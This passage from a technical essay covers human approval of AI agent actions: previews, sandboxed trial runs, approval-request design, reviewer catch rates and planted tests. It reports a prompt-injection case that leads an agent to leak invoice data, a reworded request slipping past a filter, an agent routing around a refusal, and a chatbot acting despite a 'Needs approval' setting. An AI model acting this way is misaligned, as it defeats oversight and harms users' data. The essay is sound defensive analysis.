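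Kubernetes already supports part of this. Besides the expected UID, a delete request can include the version of the object that the operator reviewed:

```json
{
  "apiVersion": "v1",
  "kind": "DeleteOptions",
  "preconditions": {
    "uid": "<UID from the approved list>",
    "resourceVersion": "<version from the approved list>"
  }
}
```

The resource version changes with every edit, so checking it before deletion protects a claim that someone has edited since the preview. With this check, adding the "keep" label to `usage-history` would have changed the version, and the server would have rejected the deletion. Harmless edits also cause rejections and require the operator to run a new preview, but that is a small inconvenience compared with losing data.

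### Scripts that have no preview

Agents often write a script instead of issuing commands one at a time, and a script has a dry-run mode only if someone adds one. An agent can add the mode itself, but then the preview is safe only if the agent's code skips every change. If the code fails to skip a deletion, the deletion runs on the live system during the preview.

Separating reading from writing is safer. One program reads the cluster and saves a list of what to delete, and a second program deletes only the items on that list. In the storage example, the first program would use a read-only account to save the names, UIDs and versions of the 12 claims. The operator would compare the list with the scheduled jobs and remove `usage-history`. The second program, running under an account that can delete, would then send 11 requests with the conditions above. The operator still has to read the second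 program, but it can be just a few lines long. This separation needn't slow the investigation. In Pegasus AI Studio, Thareja and colleagues let agents read without approval, partly to keep diagnosis fast.

Some harnesses scan a script before running it. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM's CUGA agent searches the code it generates for calls to tools that an administrator has marked as sensitive, and pauses for a person's approval if it finds one. In a demonstration, a filter that runs before the scan blocked a request to delete every contact in a customer database. The demonstration then assumed that a reworded request had got past the filter and led the agent to write code that would drop a database. The scan found the call and paused the agent.

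Scanning the code is better than judging only the request, because the code is closer to what will happen. But Shlomov and colleagues measured how many tasks the agent completed, not how many dangerous calls the scan caught. A scan for known tool names can also miss a deletion inside another program that the script starts. For example, the command `make clean` normally removes temporary build files, but a separate file in the project determines what it deletes, which could include the source code and its history.

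Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, use that example to argue for running the command first and approving it afterwards. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of an isolated workspace, runs the command there and records which files it changed, which protected files it read and which network connections it attempted. A reviewing model receives a short report of these effects. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

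In one case, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, but the command would also have dropped three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

To measure the benefit, Wu, Chen and colleagues used 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The same reviewing model judged them with different information:

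| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a command's effects prevented harm in only four more tasks than observing them, and it led the reviewer to block most of the harmless commands as well. An operator would soon switch off a check like that. But even an accurate report of the effects needs a reviewer who can interpret it. When a weaker model reviewed the commands, observed effects reduced the share of harmless commands wrongly blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

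YoloFS, the file system in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), holds an agent's file changes in a staging area, shows them to the agent after each command, and lets the user review them before they become permanent. In tests by Wu, Chen and colleagues, 35.3% of dangerous tasks still ended in harm with YoloFS, largely because the agent often failed to undo the damage. That figure reflects the agent's own corrections, and a person reviewing the changes at the end might have caught more.

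Neither system can safely preview a command that acts on a live cluster. Caper can restore files in its own workspace but not a volume that a remote server has deleted, so it disables the network during the trial. A script that deletes storage claims would therefore fail to connect, and the report would show that the script tried to reach the cluster but not which claims it would have deleted. To see that, the operator would have to run the script against a disposable test cluster with copies of the same objects.

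## What an approval request should show

A preview helps only if the operator sees it when deciding, but the usual approval request shows only the next command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them, and lists uninformative approval requests among the causes in 31. Some requests are too complicated to read quickly. In an example from Codex, the user asks the agent to change one word in one file, and the approval request shows a chain of shell commands that checks whether the file exists, changes the word and searches for the result. Short commands such as `python3 setup.py` can be just as hard to judge, because they run whatever the script contains.

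People can still approve an action they should reject when the request describes it in plain language. In Yan's experiment, every request described the action in ordinary words, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 12 still let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which had nothing to do with the day's tasks.

### A permitted step in a forbidden task

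Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that reconciles supplier invoices. The user tells it to send only summary totals to the external auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains hidden instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

The user has allowed the agent to send files and has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. A reviewer who checks all three details will approve the request, and the auditor will receive the data that the user wanted to withhold. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. To catch it, the reviewer has to connect the request with an earlier step and with the user's original restriction, whereas a forbidden recipient would be visible in the request itself.

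The storage example has the same problem even though there is no attacker, because the delete command doesn't show that a scheduled job needs one of the 12 claims.

Attaching the full log would give the reviewer the missing facts, but a long task may have dozens of log entries, of which perhaps two matter.

### Four principles for a better request

Hossain and colleagues propose that a request should do four things:

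1. **Restate the user's restriction.** It should appear word for word, because a reviewer who typed it an hour ago may remember it loosely.
2. **Show the exact action.** The tool, the file and the recipient should come from a recorder that captures the agent's real calls, and not from the agent's paraphrase.
3. **State the combined consequence.** One short statement should say what the action will bring about, given everything that came before it.
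4. **Link each claim to its evidence.** The reviewer should be able to open the log entry behind each claim, and missing evidence should appear as missing.

The Cumulative Consent Ledger is an interface built on these principles. For the invoices, it quotes the restriction at the top and shows the file's history beside the pending transfer. Just above the buttons, it states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor. It leaves the reviewer to compare this statement with the restriction and decide whether the transfer violates it.

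### Two requests for the same deletion

Suppose that the operator in the storage example had typed "Free storage in staging. Keep anything a team still needs." A poor approval request for the deletion could look like this:

```
The agent wants to run:
  kubectl delete pvc -n staging $(cat unused.txt)
Reason: remove 12 unused storage claims

[Yes]  [Yes, and don't ask again for kubectl delete]  [No]
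```

The request is accurate by Kubernetes' definition of "unused". But it doesn't identify the cluster, the names are in a file that the operator can't see, and it presents the items as unused when the operator should be checking whether they are. The middle button would also approve later deletions of any kind.

A better request for the same action would be:

```
YOUR REQUEST
  "Free storage in staging. Keep anything a team still needs."

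ACTION
  Delete 12 storage claims in cluster test-eu, namespace staging:
  build-cache, build-cache-old, demo-2025, import-tmp,
  load-test-1, load-test-2, old-search, preview-17,
  preview-22, reports-copy, thumbnails-tmp, usage-history

EVIDENCE (select a number to open the log entry)
  [1] 14:05  No pod refers to any of the 12 claims
  [2] 14:06  All 12 volumes have the reclaim policy "Delete"
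  [3] 14:06  The scheduled job monthly-usage names usage-history
  Not checked: programs scaled down to zero pods, backups

CONSEQUENCE
  The cluster will destroy the data on all 12 volumes [2].
  No pod is using them now [1], but monthly-usage is set to use
  usage-history at its next run [3].

[Delete these 12 once]  [Edit the list]
[Refuse]  [Refuse, and stop deleting claims]
If nobody answers, the agent waits and deletes nothing.
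```

An operator who reads this may well remove `usage-history` from the list. If nobody had queried the scheduled jobs, the request should list them under "Not checked". That would make the request weaker, but the operator could still ask about them. The better version omits "don't ask again" on purpose, because a request for a permanent deletion is a bad place to approve future ones.

### What the experiment found

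Hossain and colleagues tested four interfaces on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each person used one interface and, after two practice rounds, decided on 12 requests from an agent working with email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Six of the requests broke the user's restriction. The study produced 960 decisions, 240 for each interface.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Correct decisions | Median time |
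|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 68.3% | 16.3 s |
| The same, plus the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 73.3% | 23.4 s |
| The same, plus the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 77.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised by the four principles | 24.2% | 85.8% | 80.8% | 33.2 s |

Adding information accounts for 22.5 points of the 30.8-point fall in unsafe approvals. The last two interfaces contained identical facts, so the difference between them measures the effect of organising them. After adjustment for task type, workflow length and similar factors, the organised version had 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so organisation may help a good deal or not at all. It did seem to save about five seconds per decision compared with the log, though the interval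 for that saving only just excludes zero.

The organised version did no better on violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface, though that sample is too small to be conclusive. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement compresses too much when data passes through several files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better.

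Reviewers also refused more legitimate actions when they saw the fuller requests, and rated them as more demanding (43.0 on a 100-point workload scale, against 27.3 for the short description). Even with the best interface, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The participants were volunteers, and on average half the requests they saw contained a violation. An engineer who sees one violation a month would know the system better but would probably be less alert, and it's hard to say which difference matters more. Hossain and colleagues also didn't register their analysis in advance, so the results need repeating.

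If the effect is close to that size, a fuller request is well worth the cost for dangerous actions. In the earlier hypothetical production deletion, with an expected loss of 50 dollars, raising the catch rate by 30.8 points would save 15.40 dollars per request, while the extra 16.9 seconds would cost 47 cents. Additional wrongful refusals would add about another dollar per request if each took ten minutes to sort out. For restarting a staging pod, the fuller request would save less than a cent, so the short one is enough for any restart that needs approval.

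### Who fills in the request

The volunteers saw statements that the researchers knew to be correct. In real use, software has to find the facts, and Hossain and colleagues warn that a wrong but confidently worded statement could produce the same automation bias the design is meant to reduce. The green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study reflected the agent's own account, which shows how easily this could happen. Hossain and colleagues want a follow-up experiment with deliberately wrong summaries.

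The monitor records the sources of every file the agent writes, rather than relying on the agent's account of what it did. It treats each new file as a descendant of those sources, even if the agent copied only part of them. This lets it connect report.csv to the raw invoice rows. The reviewer doesn't see violations that the monitor misses, and it missed seven of 120 scripted ones. It flagged 107 and returned "unknown" for the other six.

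The monitor caught 86.2% of violations that depend on earlier steps when it had a full record, but only 63.8% when parts were missing. Gaps in the record are likely on a live system, where an agent can act through a shell, a script or a cloud provider's API.

Tracking files would not have saved the monthly job's data either, since no file connects the job to the agent's work. Somebody has to decide in advance that every request to delete a storage claim should list the scheduled jobs, the reclaim policies and any programs scaled down to zero. The harness can run the short queries that find these, so the request can include them even if the agent didn't think to check.

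Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions. They tested this with two small open-weight models as agents. When the monitor blocked every action it flagged or couldn't judge, the runs that ended in an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model, and from 58 to 7 for the other. But each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. So a person needn't see the clear violations. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending reviewers the "unknown" cases, with a note of what is missing, which seems a much better use of their attention.

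### Approving a plan or each step

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but 3% of single requests, according to Anthropic. Part of that gap may exist because a plan covers more actions, so it may overstate the advantage of showing operators plans. If users objected to 3% of actions in either setting, a plan with 16 actions would contain at least one objectionable action about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶), even if nobody read plans more closely than single requests. Anthropic doesn't report how many actions the plans covered.

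People also reject plans over personal taste. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) watched 12 people use a web agent that presents an editable plan before it starts. Participants often changed the plan, usually to add a personal preference. That is a good reason to show plans, but it is little evidence that people would catch a dangerous one. Anthropic planted its dangerous commands in single requests, so there is no comparable catch rate for plans.

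A plan can also be persuasive and wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Involving people at both stages helped to repair flawed plans and failed steps, but it didn't help them judge when to trust the result, possibly because the plans looked plausible even when they were wrong. Their involvement also tired them mentally, lowered their confidence in their decisions and, in some tasks, made the plan worse.

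In the storage example, the plan might be "list the claims, find the unused ones, delete them". An operator who approves this sensible-looking plan accepts the agent's definition of "unused" before anyone has seen the names of the claims to be deleted. If the agent instead sends 12 separate requests, the operator sees one name at a time and never sees how much the agent is about to delete in total. The operator should probably approve the plan as a method first and then, once the agent has its list, approve or edit all 12 deletions in a single request.

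Being able to interrupt the agent doesn't replace that second request. Six of the eight people in Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take control of the agent at any time.

Requests can be redundant too. Three of Mozannar and colleagues' participants found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after asking for the change themselves. But three participants also complained that the agent had failed to incorporate their changes, so dropping the second approval would be risky. Showing only the lines that changed would make that approval quick.

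### The answers an operator can give

Most requests offer yes and no, often with a broader yes. Operators need more choices than that:

| Answer | What it should do | In the storage task |
|---|---|---|
| Approve once | Run exactly this action, then expire | Delete these 12 claims |
| Approve a class | Run similar actions without asking, within a stated limit | Read any scheduled job in staging until the task ends |
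| Refuse | Block this action and let the agent propose another | Keep the 12 claims; the agent may suggest something else |
| Refuse the approach | Block every route to the same effect | Delete no claims, whether by command, script or cloud API |
| Edit | Run the operator's version instead | Remove `usage-history` and delete the other 11 |

**Approving a class of actions** is the riskiest answer, because it covers many actions that the request doesn't describe. The Codex request about changing one word also included the option "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". The command `sed -i` edits files in place, so a user who chose that option would have approved edits to many other files as well. A request with such an option should show which actions the approval would cover and when it would end.

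Describing the class in plain language, such as "deleting things", creates a different problem because something must decide which tools delete things. Yan built a model-based classifier for this and simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered and stopped 4% that it shouldn't have.

Taking back a broad approval can be hard. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer, they found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but reopened sessions still had it.

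Labels can also mislead. Michael and Roesner saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". It explained that it had inferred permission from their prompt. Vendors change these products often, so an operator should test a setting on something harmless before relying on it.

**Refusing the approach** needs a separate button because an agent may treat a plain "no" as an obstacle to work around. Salerno and colleagues describe a practitioner whose agent stopped asking and took another route. The practitioner had no way to indicate whether a "no" applied to one action or the whole approach. To enforce a refusal of the approach, the harness should also withdraw the agent's permission to delete claims until the task ends.

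Editing is the most useful answer in the storage task, because the reviewer can remove the one bad deletion and approve the other 11. Magentic-UI's approval requests offered only approve and disapprove, and four of the 12 participants asked for a third option. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a "Modify" button that opens the action's details for editing. Unticking a name on a list is safer than retyping a command, which could introduce a new mistake. The harness should then run the edited version itself, because an agent that receives the edit as a comment may not follow it.

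*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises that the request also state what happens if the operator doesn't answer, and that the agent pause in that case. Waiting does little harm when the task is to free some storage, but it can do serious harm during an outage, so a team should decide beforehand who answers when the operator is away.

### Typing to confirm

Some interfaces make people type something, such as the name of the object, before a destructive action. The best evidence that this prevents mistakes comes from hospitals, where doctors sometimes enter an order for the wrong patient. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes a randomised trial by Adelman and colleagues in a large hospital system. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to confirm them. Another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open.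 Compared with no check, the click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% and the typing reduced them by 41%.

Typing also takes longer than clicking, so the trial doesn't show whether the effect came from recalling the details or from the pause, or whether a forced delay alone would work. The doctors chose the patients themselves, whereas an operator reviewing an agent's request could copy a name from it without thinking.

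Still, picking the wrong patient from a list is much like picking the wrong cluster. For a rare and permanent deletion, having the operator type the cluster and namespace from memory seems worth the few seconds, as long as the harness collects the answer where the agent can't supply it. At PocketOS, the agent guessed that its deletion would affect only staging. Requiring someone to type the name of the affected environment could have exposed the mistake. This check would not help with `usage-history`, because the operator would correctly type "staging".

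## How often people catch a dangerous action

Even a good approval request works only if the operator reads it and refuses when the action is wrong. In experiments, people caught between about one in seven and about three in four dangerous actions, depending on who reviewed the requests, what they saw and how often something was wrong.

### One dangerous command per session

The lowest figure comes from an Anthropic coding study of 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment, not on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation focused on their answers to approval requests. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

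Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% interval about 12% to 16%).

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue therefore seems to matter a good deal, but it can't be the main reason for the low average, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Some of the decline may have another cause, since people who click quickly may get through more requests and so see more of the late dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap.

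Anthropic has an interest in the result because it was promoting its own permission classifier as a replacement for manual approval. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused.

The testers also had no stake in the systems. Nothing in a test environment could matter much, so they had less reason to read each request than an engineer responsible for a production database. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful than they would have been alone.

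Each tester saw only one dangerous request, so the experiment can't show whether one person in seven is reliably careful or everyone has a one-in-seven chance of noticing. A team could give the riskiest approvals to reliably careful people if there are any, but choosing a different reviewer won't help if everyone is equally likely to miss a dangerous command.

The experiment is good evidence that ordinary approval requests can fail to stop a dangerous action most of the time, even when the danger is obvious. It is weaker evidence about how often an experienced engineer would miss one on a familiar cluster. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions in high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which is sound advice only if they review more carefully than the testers did.

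### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Claude Code users grant 97% of approval requests. Anthropic says most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but it takes the figure as a sign that many users approve commands without reading them.

People may well miss dangerous actions, but a high approval rate doesn't show that they do. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, which is more than Claude Code users approve. Suppose two operators each review 1,000 requests, including one dangerous command, and refuse 30. The first refuses the dangerous command and 29 others, while the second refuses 30 clumsy but harmless commands and approves the dangerous one. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second a catch rate of zero.

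*Habituation at the Gate* followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. They approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, and they commented less as time went on.

Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The agents' changes didn't get smaller either. But the agents received updates during the study, and the researchers didn't directly measure code quality. The code may have improved, in which case the reviewers were right to approve more of it.

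### What developers say about their habits

Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. The share who said they often did so was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet, external services or connected tools (36%).

Developers who reviewed code carefully were only slightly less likely to approve actions without close review. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.41 to 1.42). One reason for the similar rates may be that the two tasks require different skills. A code reviewer examines a finished change and can return to it later, whereas a person approving an action has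 to predict what a command will do, often in the middle of other work.

Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed, were more careful in some respects. They less often approved these four types of action unread:

- reading secrets or other sensitive files
- accessing personal, customer or proprietary data
- changing deployment, database or production settings
- running destructive or privileged commands

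Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, which would also support using previews. But people who inspect diffs may simply be more careful. Good habits didn't always go with careful approval, since developers who consulted documentation approved access to secrets without reading the request more often than those who didn't.

Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without reading it, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more unread approvals than the others for six of the seven types of action.

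People who delegate more may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, so the result doesn't establish that learning about incidents makes people careless. Some may also rely on watching the agent and interrupting it, as 57% of the developers said they did. That can work for a long edit, but not for a deletion that finishes in seconds. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that circulating incident reports will by itself make operators read approval requests.

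These figures are all self-reported, and people may misremember or play down a habit they find embarrassing. Responding to a familiar, low-risk command "without close review" can also be sensible. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about standing rules, so they can't tell how many risky actions ran without any request. They also discarded about two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly.

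### Habituation

People respond less and less to something that keeps happening without consequence. This is called habituation, and security warnings are a well-studied case. People look at a warning less each time it appears, and over days and weeks fewer of them obey it. A day without warnings restores part of the response. Changing a warning's appearance slows the decline but doesn't stop it, so an agent's request to delete a production volume should at least look different from its request to restart a pod.

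Some practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described clicking through familiar approval requests. Getting used to the requests can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105 of its 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent run everything without asking, in many cases to avoid hundreds of requests per session. Measured catch rates exclude such sessions because they cover only requests that somebody sees. If a quarter of dangerous commands ran in sessions with requests turned off and people caught 13.6% of the rest, the overall catch rate would be about 10%.

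### Over-reliance on the agent

Automation bias may help explain why even fresh testers missed so much, because it can affect the first request of the day. A typical request includes the agent's own reason, such as "remove 12 unused storage claims", and an operator who trusts the agent may check the command against that reason instead of against the cluster.

The clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

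An operator who has just approved ten sensible requests is in much the same position as the radiologists after their first ten mammograms. The radiologists' results suggest that an experienced engineer would catch more than Anthropic's testers did, but would still miss many errors that they could have spotted without the agent's explanation. The comparison is loose, since the radiologists were rating images and almost a third of the later suggestions they received were wrong.

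AI errors can still mislead people who have been trained to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course that included this training. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only on the three cases with flawed recommendations, the loss on those cases was about 23 points.

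### Missing what is rare

People miss a target more often when it seldom appears. Wolfe and colleagues first showed this in visual search, where a person looks for one kind of item among many. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that misses rose from 7% to 30% when Wolfe's team cut the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%. Professionals also miss targets, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

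A person can miss a target because they can't tell it from everything else, or because they want a lot of evidence before they call anything a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test which of these changes when targets become rare. People wanted much more evidence, by 1.80 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from everything else didn't reliably change. Smaller studies found larger effects, so the average may be too high.

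Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds drift from the task. This is compatible with an explanation based on expectation, since someone who expects to find nothing has little reason to concentrate.

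The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues may have done much better than Anthropic's testers because they saw unsafe requests far more often. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, and they refused 45% of the unsafe ones even with an ordinary short description. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous request per session. If it came after 50 others, about 2% of the requests up to that point were dangerous, which is within the range that most experiments on rare targets have used.

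A rough calculation shows that reluctance to refuse could account for the whole gap. The volunteers with the short description also refused 8.3% of legitimate requests. Signal detection theory, the standard model for such decisions, measures a person's ability to tell the two kinds apart as

**d′ = z(unsafe refused) − z(legitimate refused) = −0.126 + 1.383 = 1.257**

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Someone with the same ability who wanted more evidence before refusing could catch 13.6% of unsafe requests, the testers' rate, while refusing only 0.9% of legitimate ones. So the testers needn't have been any worse at recognising danger.

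That doesn't prove that rarity caused the gap. The volunteers only had to judge requests and had practised twice, whereas each request interrupted the testers' coding task. But the dangerous commands shown to the testers should have been easier to spot, since Anthropic describes them as clearly dangerous, while many of the violations shown to the volunteers depended on earlier steps.

Yan's experiment is also some evidence that rarity doesn't fully explain why people miss dangerous actions. Overreach made up 7 of the 18 requests for people who decided on every action, and 7 of 10 for people whose requests a model had filtered first. If rarity were the only cause, the second group should have approved less of the overreach, but it approved slightly more (46.1%, compared with 40.3%), a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps frequency stops mattering once bad requests are common, or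 people assumed that the model had already removed the worst ones.

Researchers have had little success in making people better at finding rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues made seven attempts, which included slowing people's responses and having two people search together. Detection improved only when people were given short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback, and this also increased false alarms. Some approval requests make the operator type the name of the cluster. Slowing people down did not help in these experiments, so if typing the name helps, it is probably because operators have to recall what they are acting on, not just because they have to wait.

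### Measuring a team's own catch rate

A team can measure how well its operators review requests on its own cluster by planting harmless test requests and counting how many the operators refuse. Published figures can't show this for a particular team.

Airports already do something similar. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. When a screener spots one, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

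For an agent, the harness can replace the text of a real request. In the storage example, it could do this:

```
The agent asked to run:
  kubectl --context=test-eu delete pvc -n staging build-cache

The operator sees:
  kubectl --context=prod-eu delete pvc -n staging --all
```

A workable procedure would be:

1. Tell operators that tests will happen, but not when.
2. Choose the moments at random, so that the tests cover both the start and the end of long sessions.
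3. Keep the planted text away from anything that could execute it. The harness should store it only as words to display.
4. Record the answer, then reveal the test at once and explain what the command would have done.
5. Show the real request and ask for a separate decision. Someone who approved the planted text has not approved the real command.

The immediate reveal also keeps operators from dismissing a real dangerous command as a test after they refuse it, as long as they know that the harness always identifies its tests. If no reveal follows, they will know that the agent proposed the command and that somebody should find out why.

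People notice some kinds of overreach far more than others. Of the 34 people in Yan's study who decided on every action, 27 refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but only four refused an unrequested call to the airport. A team should therefore plant several kinds of error and count each kind separately. The example above tests whether the operator notices the wrong cluster and `--all`. It doesn't test whether they would catch an error like the one involving `usage-history`, where the command is correct and the mistake is in the list. To test for that, the team could plant a list that includes a claim that a scheduled job uses, with the evidence visible in the request.

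Small numbers of tests give only a rough answer. If operators catch a share s of n planted requests, an approximate 95% interval for the true catch rate is

**[s + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n + 0.96/n²)] / (1 + 3.84/n)**

If reviewers catch 4 of 30 dangerous actions, the measured rate is 13%, but the confidence interval runs from about 5% to 30%. That interval is calculated as if the 30 results were independent. If the tests were split among only three people, they would provide less information than tests on 30 different people, and the real uncertainty would be greater.

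A rough estimate is sometimes enough to make a decision. At either end of that range, asking a person is worthwhile for the hypothetical production deletion but not for the staging restart, so more testing wouldn't change either decision.

Showing that a new request format works takes much longer. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 13.6% to 25%, a team would need about 190 tests with the old format and 190 with the new one. Ten operators who each got one test a week would need about nine months to complete them.

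Planted tests may also improve detection a little. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 81 students searched for two kinds of letter, with 50 planted targets among 250 ordinary trials. Detection of real targets rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. But for the letter that made up only a fifth of the planted targets, the gain was small and could have been due to chance. If the same is true of reviewing agents' actions, practice on wrong-namespace deletions would do little to help reviewers catch leaked tokens. Reviewers would also not tolerate one planted request for every five real ones in daily work, and the benefit might disappear at a lower frequency. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such tests into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. The main reason to plant requests is therefore to measure the catch rate.

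Operators should get feedback only on the tests. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback, especially when someone misses a planted target. However, Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made people even more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because nearly every message confirmed that there was nothing to find. Congratulating operators on each safe approval could have the same effect.

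### Counting false refusals

A catch rate means little without the false refusal rate, which is the share of legitimate actions that the reviewer refuses. A reviewer who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100% but also blocks every legitimate action.

| Reviewers | Requests that were unsafe | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid testers (Anthropic) | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
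| 20 volunteers with a short description (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| 34 people without a software background who decided on every action (Yan) | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because "unsafe" ranges from a clearly dangerous command to an unrequested phone call. But they show that when danger is rare, even an operator with a decent catch rate can refuse many legitimate requests. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and that an operator performs like the volunteers in the second row. For every dangerous action caught, the operator would refuse about 185 legitimate ones. Sorting those out at ten minutes each would take about 31 hours, which would cost $3,100 at $100 an hour. That would be acceptable if each dangerous action destroyed $50,000 worth of data, but far too much if it only caused a $20 restart.

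When dangerous actions are rare, operators are right to want more evidence before refusing one, provided that approving a dangerous action does about as much harm as refusing a safe one. But operators get used to approving hundreds of requests where a mistake would do little harm, and they bring the same habit to a request where a mistake would be serious.

False refusals are harder to count than missed tests, because people refuse for many reasons. An operator may turn down a harmless command because it is clumsy, or because they have changed their mind about the task. The harness can log every refusal with a one-click reason, and a colleague can review a sample to judge which ones were mistakes. The team should start tracking the rate of false refusals before the first planted test. If operators believe their managers care only about missed tests, the easiest way to improve their score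 is to refuse anything unfamiliar. People who find that this holds up their work may end up switching the requests off.

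## Letting a second model review actions

Some operators switch approval requests off, and many of the rest click through them. Vendors now offer both groups a permission classifier, a second model that decides whether an agent's action may run without asking a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced one as a research preview in March. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Many operators therefore use a permission classifier without having chosen to.

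### From command to decision

When the agent proposes an action, auto mode handles it in up to six steps, as Anthropic describes them:

1. The harness lets through tools that only read, such as file search, and anything that a narrow standing rule allows. While auto mode is on, it ignores rules broad enough to run any code.
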